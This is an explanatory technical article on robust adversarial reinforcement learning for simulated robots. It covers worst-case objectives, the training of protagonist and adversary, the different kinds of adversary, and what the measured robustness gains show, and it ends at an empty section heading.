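# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: how it works and what its gains reflect

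## What is robust adversarial reinforcement learning meant to achieve?

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning is a way of training controllers, mostly for simulated robots, so that they keep working when the physics changes. It trains two policies together. The protagonist learns the task, such as walking or balancing a pole. The adversary disturbs the robot by pushing it or by altering its commands or physical properties, and receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. The name comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), but the idea of designing a controller against a hostile disturbance is decades older and comes from control theory.

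### Policies that fit only one simulator

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward at every step. A policy maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted less. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, measure the returns, and adjust the policy's parameters (in deep learning, the weights of a neural network) so that action sequences with high returns become more probable and those with low returns less probable.

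Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, so researchers do most of it in simulation, but no simulator is completely accurate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways simulators go wrong. Mass and friction are hard to measure and drift as parts wear. Simulators treat limbs as rigid, though real ones bend. Few simulators model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, reducing motor torque. A policy can also earn a high return in simulation by exploiting these errors. According to the survey, however, a simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because a policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality will still transfer to the real robot.

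A slight mismatch between training and test conditions is enough to break an ordinary policy. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9 in the simulator's units. Each policy made the hopper fall over at masses only slightly different from the one used in training. They then trained a policy on masses drawn from a bell curve around 6, updating it only on the worst tenth of its runs. That policy kept the hopper upright over the whole range and lost almost no performance at any single mass. The hopper's mechanics therefore allowed a policy to be both robust and high-performing, and the earlier policies were fragile because training at a single mass did not reward robustness.

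Ten years later, the problem is smaller but still there. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust training methods, including robust adversarial reinforcement learning, with 6 standard ones under 220 changes to the test conditions. On a scale that sets two reference returns at 0 and 100, the robust group scored 10.3 points higher under the mildest changes but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe. When they tested two of the strongest robust policies under several kinds of change at once, changes to the dynamics reduced performance the most.

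### Three objectives

"Robust" can mean several things, and much of the argument about adversarial training depends on which of them a method optimizes. Below, $J(\pi, P)$ denotes the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition rule $P$, and $P_0$ denotes the nominal environment, which is the training simulator with its standard physics and no disturbance.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the nominal return, $J(\pi, P_0)$.

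Domain randomization draws the physical parameters $P$ at random for each episode and maximizes the average return, $\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \rho}[J(\pi, P)]$, where the designer picks the distribution $\rho$. A wider $\rho$ covers more possible simulator errors. But it also makes the learning problem harder and may produce a more cautious policy, as *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

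The worst-case objective needs no distribution, only an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of environments that the policy must cope with:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; J(\pi, P)$$

The policy that attains this maximum is called the maximin policy. *ADARL* (2025) credits this approach to uncertain dynamics, known as the robust Markov decision process, to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

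A made-up example shows how the objectives come apart. Suppose that two walking policies earn these returns with a body of standard weight, a lighter one and a heavier one:

| | Standard body (nominal) | Lighter body | Heavier body | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Policy B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

A has the higher nominal and average returns, while B has the higher worst-case return. The average depends on how often the heavier body appears. If it appears half the time and the other two a quarter each, A's average drops to 57.5 and B's to 63.75. The worst-case ranking doesn't depend on these frequencies, which is useful to a designer who doesn't know how likely a heavier body is. But ignoring the frequencies also makes the objective pessimistic, since B gives up 30 points of nominal return to do better on a body that may never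 appear. If a third policy earns 90, 90 and 40, a different policy is best under each of the three objectives.

Other objectives fall between the average and the worst case. Rajeswaran and colleagues maximize the average return over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of environments, a quantity called conditional value at risk. With $\epsilon = 1$ this is the average over all environments, and reducing $\epsilon$ moves the objective towards the worst case.

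### Why bring in a second player?

The inner minimum is the difficult part of the worst-case objective, because it requires finding the environment in which the current policy does worst, and that environment changes whenever the policy changes. Adversarial training uses the second learner to do this search, which turns the problem into a two-player zero-sum Markov game. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which both players see the same state at each step and choose simultaneously, one an action and the other a disturbance. The next state depends on both choices, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

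A pure strategy in such a game is one fixed policy, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is pure and loses every round to an opponent that plays paper, whereas choosing each move with probability one third breaks even against anybody. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. Let $v(\mu, \nu)$ be the protagonist's expected return when it plays $\mu$ and the adversary plays $\nu$. Then Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, write the condition for an equilibrium $(\mu^*, \nu^*)$ in the form

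$$v(\mu, \nu^*) \;\le\; v(\mu^*, \nu^*) \;\le\; v(\mu^*, \nu) \qquad \text{for all } \mu, \nu.$$

The right-hand inequality guarantees that a protagonist playing $\mu^*$ receives at least the equilibrium return, whatever the adversary does. The left-hand inequality implies that no other strategy has a higher worst-case return, because any other $\mu$ earns at most the equilibrium return against $\nu^*$. An equilibrium strategy for the protagonist is therefore a maximin strategy.

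The guarantee covers only disturbances the adversary could apply in the game, and it holds only if the protagonist has reached the equilibrium. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), an equilibrium is certain to exist when the sets of states and actions are finite. Robots, however, have continuous states and actions, and in some games the only equilibria are mixed.

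A 1994 experiment shows how misleading a test against familiar opponents can be. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman trained programs to play a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. One program trained against another learner of the same design, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without accounting for the opponent's choice. It won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze the program and trained a challenger solely to beat it. The frozen program won no games against this challenger. A program trained with a minimax version of the same algorithm, which chooses actions based on the opponent's worst possible reply in every state, won 37.5% against its own challenger. Perfect play would have broken even, so this program had not quite reached the equilibrium.

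### Modelling error as an opponent

The link between games and inaccurate models comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that engineers developed in the late twentieth century. When a disturbance $w$ enters a machine under feedback control, it produces an error $z$, such as the distance from the desired position. The H-infinity norm is the largest ratio of the size of $z$ to the size of $w$ over all disturbances. The designer looks for a controller that keeps this norm at or below some number $\gamma$.

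The reason for caring about that ratio is a result called the small gain theorem. Suppose the model of the machine is wrong. The discrepancy acts like a disturbance that the machine's own behaviour generates, in other words a feedback path from $z$ back to $w$. The theorem says that the whole loop stays stable for every stable feedback path of this kind whose gain is below $1/\gamma$. The smaller the $\gamma$ a designer can achieve, the larger the modelling errors that the controller can survive. In the form of a game, the controller minimizes and the disturbance maximizes

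$$\int_0^\infty \left( |z(t)|^2 - \gamma^2 |w(t)|^2 \right) dt,$$

so $\gamma^2$ works as a price on disturbance. The opponent may push as hard as it likes, but it pays for every push.

Morimoto and Doya explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that disturbances caused by modelling error can be strongly correlated, so the standard assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold. Treating the error as random noise would be simpler, but it can fail for this reason.

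For example, if a simulator assumes a body has mass $m$ but its real mass is $m + \delta$, Newton's second law gives $(m+\delta)a = F$ for the real body under a force $F$, or equivalently $ma = F - \delta a$. The heavier body moves exactly as the simulated one would if an extra force $-\delta a$ opposed its acceleration. Similarly, if the real friction coefficient exceeds the assumed one by $\Delta c$, the simulator is missing a force $-\Delta c \, v$ that opposes the velocity $v$.

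If friction is ignored, a 3 kg pendulum with a motor at its pivot behaves like a 1 kg pendulum with two thirds of the motor's torque cancelled. Gravity doesn't affect the comparison because its pull is proportional to mass. The extra mass therefore acts like a disturbance that always opposes the motor, whereas random pushes of the same average size would help about as often as they hurt.

A policy trained against forces can be expected to cope with changed masses if the adversary can produce the force that corresponds to a heavier body. The heavier body is then one of the adversary's options, so the protagonist's return with that body cannot fall below its worst case in the game. The adversary must be strong enough and push in the right place, since a force on the foot cannot in general imitate a heavier torso. Its options also include pushes far harsher than any real change of mass, and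 a policy that prepares for all of them may be more cautious than it needs to be.

### From the pendulum to deep networks

Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in a 2000 conference paper and a 2005 journal version. In their design, a critic learns to estimate future reward, an actor learns to choose the control action, and a disturber learns to choose the disturbance. The disturber tries to minimize the reward, which includes an extra term $\gamma^2 w^2$ that penalizes it for larger disturbances $w$. The actor and disturber each add a little random variation to their output. When the outcome is better than the critic predicted, the actor's parameters move towards the variation it just tried, and the disturber's parameters move away from the variation it tried. When the outcome is worse, both move in the opposite direction.

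Their main test was a pendulum that a motor must swing up and hold upright. Training used a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. With 3 kg and a coefficient of 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and a standard one failed. The robust controller did worse under the training physics, where it needed more swings than the standard one. This result came from a variant that computes the best action and the worst disturbance from the slope of the value function. The test was milder when the actor and disturber were separate learners. Morimoto's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reports success at 1.3 kg and a coefficient of 0.2, where the standard actor failed. Morimoto trained the two in turns because, when both explore at once, it is hard to tell whose variation caused the outcome. The learned disturbance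 had almost the opposite shape to the learned control, as expected from the torque calculation for a heavier pendulum.

The thesis also found that the controller could lift more weight when the penalty $\gamma$ was lower. Standard reinforcement learning, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty, gave a controller that could lift at most 1.70 kg. The limit rose to 1.76 kg at $\gamma = 0.6$, 2.00 kg at 0.5, and 2.50 kg at 0.4. H-infinity theory predicts this trend, though a pendulum with two state variables is much simpler than a walking robot.

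Pinto and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks and simulated walking bodies, training the policy and its adversary in alternation. They argued that a designer who wants a walker trained on carpet to cope with ice cannot list every parameter that might differ or sample every possible disturbance, but an adversary can be trained to apply the disturbances that make the current policy fail. They also hoped to make training more reliable, since on hard tasks only a small fraction of ordinary runs produced a stable walk.

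Pinto and colleagues cap the adversary's force, whereas Morimoto and Doya penalize it. Pinto and colleagues liken the cap to the fraction $\epsilon$ in the conditional value at risk, because a stronger adversary makes the protagonist train on worse outcomes. The comparison is informal, and no formula connects a given force to a percentile. If the cap is zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, the protagonist can never do the task.

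Robust adversarial reinforcement learning aims for a pair of policies whose return approaches the game's equilibrium value, because solving the game exactly would take too much computation. Training may not reach that value. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which traces the same line of work back to H-infinity control, describes learned adversaries as a frequent source of instability, oscillation and robustness that is only local.

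## How does the training work, and what can the adversary change?

Pinto and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by training the two policies in turns. In each state $s_t$ the protagonist $\mu$ picks a motor command $a_t$ and the adversary $\nu$ picks a disturbance $w_t$. The protagonist tries to raise, and the adversary to lower, the expected total

$$R(\mu, \nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\right].$$

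### Taking turns

Training starts from two networks with random parameters and repeats this cycle:

1. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes with both policies acting, and use the protagonist's actions and rewards to improve the protagonist. Do this $N_\mu$ times, with a fresh batch each time.
2. Freeze the improved protagonist. Run batches in the same way, but use the adversary's actions and rewards to improve the adversary. Do this $N_\nu$ times.

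Freezing one player gives the other an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. For the protagonist, a fixed adversary is just part of the physics, with the transition rule

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \nu(s)}\left[P(s' \mid s, a, w)\right],$$

so any standard algorithm can carry out the update. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can shift the policy's action probabilities. Each player had a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training ran for 100 iterations on the easiest task and 500 on the others. At no point does the algorithm compute an equilibrium, which would take time exponential in the number of available actions.

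The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that trains against a fixed opponent can overfit to it. Each cycle ends by updating the adversary, so the final protagonist has never trained against the final adversary.

Recent work keeps this scheme but changes parts of it. *UACER* (2025) trains the adversary first in each cycle. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a study of small aircraft, replaces TRPO with proximal policy optimization, a simpler related algorithm. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, and stores each player's experience separately.

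### Where the forces act

The 2017 experiments used five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. All of them move in a plane, and the designers chose where the adversary could push:

| Robot | Motors | What the adversary controls |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (a pole on a cart) | 1 | A 2D force on the centre of the pole |
| Half-cheetah (a torso with two legs) | 6 | 2D forces on the torso and both feet |
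| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | 2 | A 3D force on the swimmer's centre |
| Hopper (a torso on one leg) | 3 | A 2D force on the foot |
| Walker2D (a torso with two legs) | 6 | 2D forces on both feet |

The simplest design would let the adversary control the same motors as the protagonist. Pinto and colleagues compared this to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred to have the adversary act on the robot's weak points. They also suggested giving it "super-powers", such as the ability to suddenly change friction or mass, but their five adversaries only applied forces.

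The learned pushes were easy to interpret. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more and risked running off the track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the protagonist could have slowed the cart to rebalance the pole. On the hopper, the adversary pushed against the direction of motion while the foot was in the air, then upwards once the foot touched the ground, to reduce its grip.

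### Does the adversary find the worst percentile?

Pinto and colleagues compare their limit on the adversary's force to the fraction $\epsilon$ in conditional value at risk. They argue that an adversary that minimizes return samples episodes from the worst percentile, and that a larger force limit corresponds to a lower percentile. Rajeswaran and colleagues optimize conditional value at risk directly, by training only on the episodes with the lowest returns.

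The last step is an analogy, because a percentile requires a probability distribution. Rajeswaran and colleagues have one since they choose how often each mass appears. The 2017 method doesn't assign probabilities to pushes, so "the worst tenth" has no definite meaning there.

An exact link between percentiles and adversaries does exist, but it needs a different kind of adversary. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, consider one that changes the probabilities of random events. At step $t$ it multiplies the probability of the transition that occurs by a factor $\delta_t$. The probabilities must still add up to one, and the product of the factors along any episode may not exceed $1/\epsilon$. Written for returns $R$ instead of costs, their result is

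$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(R) = \min_{\delta_1 \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \,\le\, 1/\epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_\delta[R].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the adversary can make one unlucky event ten times as likely, or each of two unlucky events about 3.2 times as likely. One such event can be the random draw of a mass at the start of an episode, so the adversary can make difficult masses up to ten times as common.

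A force limit differs from Chow and colleagues' budget in two ways. First, it applies to each step separately, so the adversary can push at full strength throughout the episode, whereas the budget runs out. Chow and colleagues describe uncertainty sets that allow the worst outcome at every step as very conservative. Second, a force creates episodes that could not otherwise happen. In the undisturbed simulator, episodes vary only because of the starting state and the randomness in the policy's actions, so no percentile of them includes an outside force pushing the hopper's foot sideways.

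### Adversaries that take over the motors

Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary the same actions as the protagonist, an option that Pinto and colleagues had not chosen. This restriction makes it possible to state exactly which set of environments the policy is trained for. Tessler and colleagues proposed two versions, each with a single strength parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary chooses the action in one step out of ten on average. Tessler and colleagues associate this version with abrupt events, such as someone pushing the robot.

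If $P$ is the nominal transition rule and $P^\nu$ is the rule that results when the adversary's policy $\nu$ acts alone, the implied set of models is

$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha = \{(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^\nu : \nu \text{ any policy}\}.$$

The rewards mix in the same proportions, since the executed action determines the reward. If the task penalizes motor effort, the protagonist is also penalized for the adversary's effort. The optimal policy in this game is a maximin policy over the set, so the designer gets a robust Markov decision process by choosing one number.

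The adversary can only send the robot where the robot's own motors could take it, which limits the set of transition rules it can produce. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) proves the same equivalence for costs that depend only on the states, where the adversary changes only the transition rule. By contrast, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) uses a set of mixtures of the nominal rule and any other transition rule, including physically impossible ones.

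The probabilistic game always has a deterministic optimal policy. Only one player's action runs at each step, so the value of a state splits into two separate parts:

$$v(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a q(s,a) + \alpha \min_{a'} q(s,a').$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ plus the discounted value of what follows. The protagonist's best action is the same whatever the adversary picks at that moment, so the protagonist gains nothing by randomizing. The adversary still influences which action is best because it affects the value of future states. A robot walking along a ledge may lose control at any step, which lowers the value of every state near the edge and makes a longer route worthwhile.

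Tessler and colleagues also proved that an alternating algorithm converges for this game. Each round has two parts:

1. Compute the protagonist's best policy against the current adversary.
2. Find the policy $\nu'$ that would hurt most over one step, given the current values, and replace the adversary $\nu$ with the mixture $(1-\eta)\nu + \eta\nu'$.

If $v_k$ is the value after round $k$, $v^*$ the equilibrium value and $\gamma$ the discount factor (unrelated to the $\gamma$ of H-infinity control), the largest error over all states shrinks according to

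$$\|v_k - v^*\|_\infty \le (1 - \eta + \gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1} - v^*\|_\infty.$$

With a full step ($\eta = 1$) and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 0.99, and 69 rounds are enough to halve the error. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.999, and the bound guarantees halving only after 693 rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect smaller steps to be less sensitive to computational errors, which would be a reason to accept the slower rate.

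The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact calculation, and the first part of every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm for the same game that doesn't require solving those problems exactly. It learns from sampled episodes and needs as few as possible, up to constant factors.

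Neither result covers neural networks, because the second part of the round averages two sets of action probabilities, and a gradient step on a network's weights does not. Tessler and colleagues call their neural-network version a heuristic. It uses deterministic policies for both players and gives the protagonist several gradient steps for each adversary step.

### Why the noisy version may need a random policy

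In the noisy version the robot always executes a blend of the two actions,

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,a'.$$

This change makes the protagonist's best action depend on what the adversary does at the same moment. Tessler and colleagues show the consequence with a problem that has only one state. Each player picks a number between $-1$ and $1$, and the protagonist's reward is the square of the blend of the two numbers, so the reward grows as the blend moves away from zero in either direction.

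Take $\alpha = 0.1$. If the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary plays $-1$, the blend is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. Always playing $-1$ gives the same result. If the protagonist instead flips a fair coin between 1 and $-1$, the adversary doesn't know which way to push, and the expected reward is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2 a'^2 \;\ge\; 0.81.$$

The adversary's best choice is to do nothing. Every deterministic policy has a worst case of 0.64 or lower, so the maximin policy here has to be random.

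An alternating algorithm also converges in the noisy game, but in each round it must solve a small max-min problem over random policies in every state. The neural-network version skips this step and searches only deterministic policies, so it can miss the optimum even if training goes perfectly. The noisy version can still be useful for robots, whose rewards seldom look like this example, but the theory gives less support to how people train it.

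### Adversaries that choose the physics

A third kind of adversary sets physical parameters such as masses and friction coefficients. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) look for the maximin policy over a range $\Omega$ of parameter values $\omega$.

M2TD3 trains a critic that takes the environment parameters $\omega$ as an input along with the state and the action. It then uses the critic's gradient to update $\omega$ to lower the estimated return and the policy to raise it.

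The worst parameters may jump from one end of the range to the other as the policy improves. For example, a policy that has just learned to handle a heavy pole may fail with a light one. A single candidate $\omega$ can get stuck near the heavy end, so M2TD3 keeps five candidates, trains against whichever looks worst, and redraws those that are too similar or rarely the worst. On a pendulum with an unknown pole mass, the average worst-case return over ten runs was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

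Tanabe and colleagues keep $\omega$ fixed for a whole episode. This suits a robot arm that was built slightly too heavy, because its mass won't change while it works. An adversary that can reset the mass at every step is stronger, but a policy trained against it may be needlessly cautious. Tanabe and colleagues compared a version of their method with M3DDPG, which assumes the worst parameters at every step, using the same underlying learning algorithm for both. The version with fixed parameters had the higher worst-case return in 17 of 19 tasks. They attribute this to M3DDPG's excess caution, but the two methods differ in other ways, including the use of several candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the parameters fixed.

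### What each kind can represent

An action-level adversary can imitate some changes of mass exactly. For example, torque has one third as much effect on a frictionless 3 kg pendulum as on a 1 kg one. In the noisy version, an adversary with $\alpha = 1/3$ can reproduce this difference by always playing $a' = -a$, which reduces the torque to $\tfrac{2}{3}a - \tfrac{1}{3}a = \tfrac{1}{3}a$. The adversary chooses its action at the same time as the protagonist, but it can learn to predict what a deterministic protagonist will do. In general, an adversary with $\alpha$ below one half can imitate bodies up to $1/(1-2\alpha)$ times as heavy, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ it can imitate a pendulum 25% heavier than the nominal one.

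The same adversary cannot reproduce the effect of a lighter pendulum. A lighter pendulum responds as though the motor had extra torque, but when the protagonist already chooses full torque, no blend of two permitted actions can produce more.

Changes in places the motors don't reach are a more general problem. Control theorists call an error in the model "matched" if the control inputs could have produced the same effect. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) writes this condition as $f(x) \in \text{Range}(B)$, where $f$ is the error and the matrix $B$ translates control inputs into changes in the state. It notes that unmatched errors affect robots with fewer motors than ways of moving, such as quadrotors and cars.

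In the cart-pole task, an adversary that acts through the motor can reproduce some modelling errors but not others, because the motor drives only the cart and not the hinge. If a uniform pole on a frictionless hinge becomes heavier, its inertia and the pull of gravity increase in proportion, so it falls just as before for a given motion of the cart. Only the pole's force on the cart changes, and the adversary can reproduce that change through the motor. Friction in the hinge, however, slows the pole's rotation directly. The adversary cannot reproduce this effect, because no force on the cart can slow the pole in the same way without also changing how the cart moves.

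Engineers sometimes correct a simulator by changing the actions sent to it, and this approach has the same limit. *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) describes a method that predicts where the real robot would go next, then looks for the simulated action that leads there. If no action does, the correction can only be approximate.

Outside forces can act on parts of the robot that its motors cannot. But the planar hopper can move in six independent ways (horizontally, vertically, by tilting, and at its three joints), and its adversary controls only two numbers. These are well suited to imitating changes in ground friction, which also acts on the foot, but are generally too few to imitate a heavier torso, which changes the forces throughout the body. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) describes a simulator that adds random forces to each of the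 robot's independent movements. A learned adversary with that much access and enough strength could in principle imitate any change in mass or friction.

A parameter adversary represents a heavier torso or an icy floor exactly, and doesn't train the protagonist on impossible bodies. But it needs a simulator with adjustable parameters and a designer who knows which ones to include. If $\Omega$ contains only masses, the policy has no guarantee against wind. Action-level adversaries don't require the designer to choose parameters, though *Taming the Adversary* describes them as better suited to faulty actions than to lasting disturbances of the dynamics.

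*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, also includes disturbances to what the policy observes, such as sensor errors. Such disturbances leave the robot's physics unchanged, so training against them addresses a different problem from a wrong mass or friction coefficient.

| Adversary | Uncertainty set implied | Guarantee available |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forces (Pinto and colleagues) | All forces up to the limit at the chosen points, free to change at every step | A worst-case return if training reaches the equilibrium; no proof that it does |
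| Action replaced with probability $\alpha$ (Tessler and colleagues) | Mixtures $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^\nu$, with rewards mixed in the same way | A deterministic optimal policy exists; convergence with finite states and exact calculation |
| Action blended with weight $\alpha$ (Tessler and colleagues) | Models in which the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha a'$ replaces the chosen action | Convergence only if each round solves a max-min problem in every state; the optimal policy may be random |
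| Physical parameters, fixed for each episode (Tanabe and colleagues) | The simulator at every parameter value in $\Omega$ | None with neural networks, since the search may miss the worst parameters |

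## What robustness gains have been measured?

Pinto and colleagues compared their method with TRPO alone, the same learning algorithm without an adversary. For each of their five simulated robots, they trained 50 policies from different random starting points. They tested the policies under four conditions: the nominal environment, pushes from a newly trained adversary, changed masses, and changed friction.

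### The 2017 experiments

In the nominal environment, adversarial training gave a higher average return than the baseline over 50 runs on the half-cheetah, swimmer, hopper and walker. Both methods solved the inverted pendulum. Adversarial training also made the hopper's returns vary much less from run to run, and reducing this variation was one of its aims.

The best single policy from each method earned these returns:

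| Robot | TRPO alone | With an adversary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | none |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2D | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

The ± figures are standard deviations of one policy's returns. They don't measure how much the best result would change if someone repeated all 50 runs.

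On the swimmer and the hopper, training with the adversary raised the average return across runs but not the return of the best run. It seems to have helped more runs reach a good gait without improving the best gait. On the half-cheetah and the walker, the best policy improved as well. One would expect a policy prepared for the worst case to give up some nominal return, so these gains are puzzling and may have another cause.

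For the second test, Pinto and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, much as Littman had done with his soccer programs. The policies that had trained with an adversary kept higher returns than the TRPO policies, which had never been pushed. Pinto and colleagues attribute the difference to practice against similar pushes, but practice against random pushes might have helped too.

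The tests with changed masses and friction are closer to the method's purpose, because neither group of policies had trained on such changes. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum's pole and of the other robots' torsos, and varied friction for the three robots with legs. They left out the swimmer because changes in mass and friction hardly affect it. The adversarially trained policies held up better in both tests. When mass and friction changed together, they earned more reward than the TRPO policies at most combinations on the hopper and the half-cheetah.

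These results support the idea that training against adversarial forces prepares a policy for different physics. But a push on the hopper's foot does not closely mimic a heavier torso, so the improvement with changed torso masses is unlikely to come from the adversary having reproduced those exact changes during training.

The experiments show that training with pushes from a learned adversary works better than training with no pushes. They don't establish whether the adversary had to be learned, because they had no control run in which random forces of the same size and kind replaced it. They also didn't include domain randomization.

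Adversarial training may also have used more simulator data than the TRPO baseline, since the protagonist and adversary learn from separate batches of episodes. Pinto and colleagues trained both methods for the same number of iterations but don't say whether the adversary's batches count towards that number. If an iteration is a full cycle with one batch for each player, the protagonist learns from as many batches as the TRPO policy, and the adversary's batches double the total simulator time. If each of these cycles instead includes several protagonist batches, the protagonist also gets more updates than the TRPO policy.

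Chen and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained a humanoid robot with a different adversarial method. They trained the plain learner for 1,500 iterations and the adversarial one for 750 two-phase cycles, so both used about 147 million simulator steps.

### Later tests with a different adversary

Two later comparisons tested a method labelled robust adversarial reinforcement learning, but with a changed design. Tanabe and colleagues compared it with M2TD3, their method that trains against the worst of several candidate settings of the physics. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tested it on the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, a set of standard tasks for such methods.

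In both comparisons, the adversary sets masses and friction coefficients instead of applying forces. Both also replaced TRPO as the main learning algorithm. Tanabe and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns from stored experience, and the suite used TD3, a later version of DDPG that corrects its tendency to overestimate values. The results therefore test the general idea of training two players against each other, not the original design with forces.

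| | Pinto and colleagues | Tanabe and colleagues | Zouitine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary controls | Forces at chosen points | Masses and friction | Masses and friction |
| Learner used with the adversary | TRPO | DDPG, with extra runs using TRPO | TD3 |
| Domain randomization included? | No | Yes, with TD3 | Yes, with TD3 |
| Training runs per task | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Masses and friction in the tests | Changed one at a time, and together for two robots | One to three parameters varied over a grid | Three parameters varied over a grid |

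Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six simulated robots, with one to three uncertain parameters in each. In one hopper task, the friction coefficient could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 3.0, with a standard value of 1.0. They tested each policy at ten values of every parameter, so a task with three parameters had 1,000 test environments. They averaged the return over 30 episodes in each environment and took the lowest average as the worst-case return.

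Tanabe and colleagues' version of robust adversarial reinforcement learning had a lower average worst-case return than their own method, M2TD3, in all 19 tasks. It also did worse than domain randomization in 18 tasks and worse than plain TD3, trained only under standard physics, in 16. But it used DDPG, while the other three had the advantage of using TD3. To remove that advantage, Tanabe and colleagues also ran their own method with DDPG. It still had the higher worst-case return in all 19 tasks. On the walker with uncertain friction, for instance, it earned 1,190, against 90 for robust adversarial reinforcement learning.

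Some of the adversarially trained policies had hardly learned the task. In a hopper task with friction between 0.1 and 2.0, the version that used TRPO averaged 444 over all friction values and 437 at the worst one, while plain TD3 averaged 2,970 and earned 2,840 at its worst. The TRPO version hopped poorly at every friction value, rather than being especially sensitive to changes in friction. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that alternating training fails to converge and that TRPO needs more data. The original experiments produced a hopper policy that earned 3,590 under standard physics, so this failure is better evidence of a problem with the modified setup than with adversarial forces.

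Tanabe and colleagues also adapted M2TD3 to an adversary that applies external forces, as in the 2017 design. They report that it again had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization and the earlier adversarial methods.

#### Worst-case training against domain randomization

The comparison between M2TD3 and domain randomization is better controlled, because both used TD3. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return in 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomization had the higher average return in 13. These results are roughly what we would expect, since M2TD3 is trained to maximize worst-case return and domain randomization to maximize average return.

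In one of the exceptions, the half-cheetah with friction between 0.1 and 3.0, domain randomization had a worst-case return of 6,760, compared with 5,270 for M2TD3. A true maximin policy has the highest worst-case return of any policy available to the learner, so M2TD3 had not found one. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns vary little across the range, raising the average also raises the worst case, and the average is easier to optimize.

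A softer version of M2TD3 trains on a weighted average of the five candidate settings instead of only the worst one, giving more weight to candidates that have often been the worst. It had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 in 9 of the 19 tasks and a lower one in 10. Training only on the worst candidate therefore brought no clear advantage, although both versions still searched for difficult environments.

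### What happens when every method uses the same learner?

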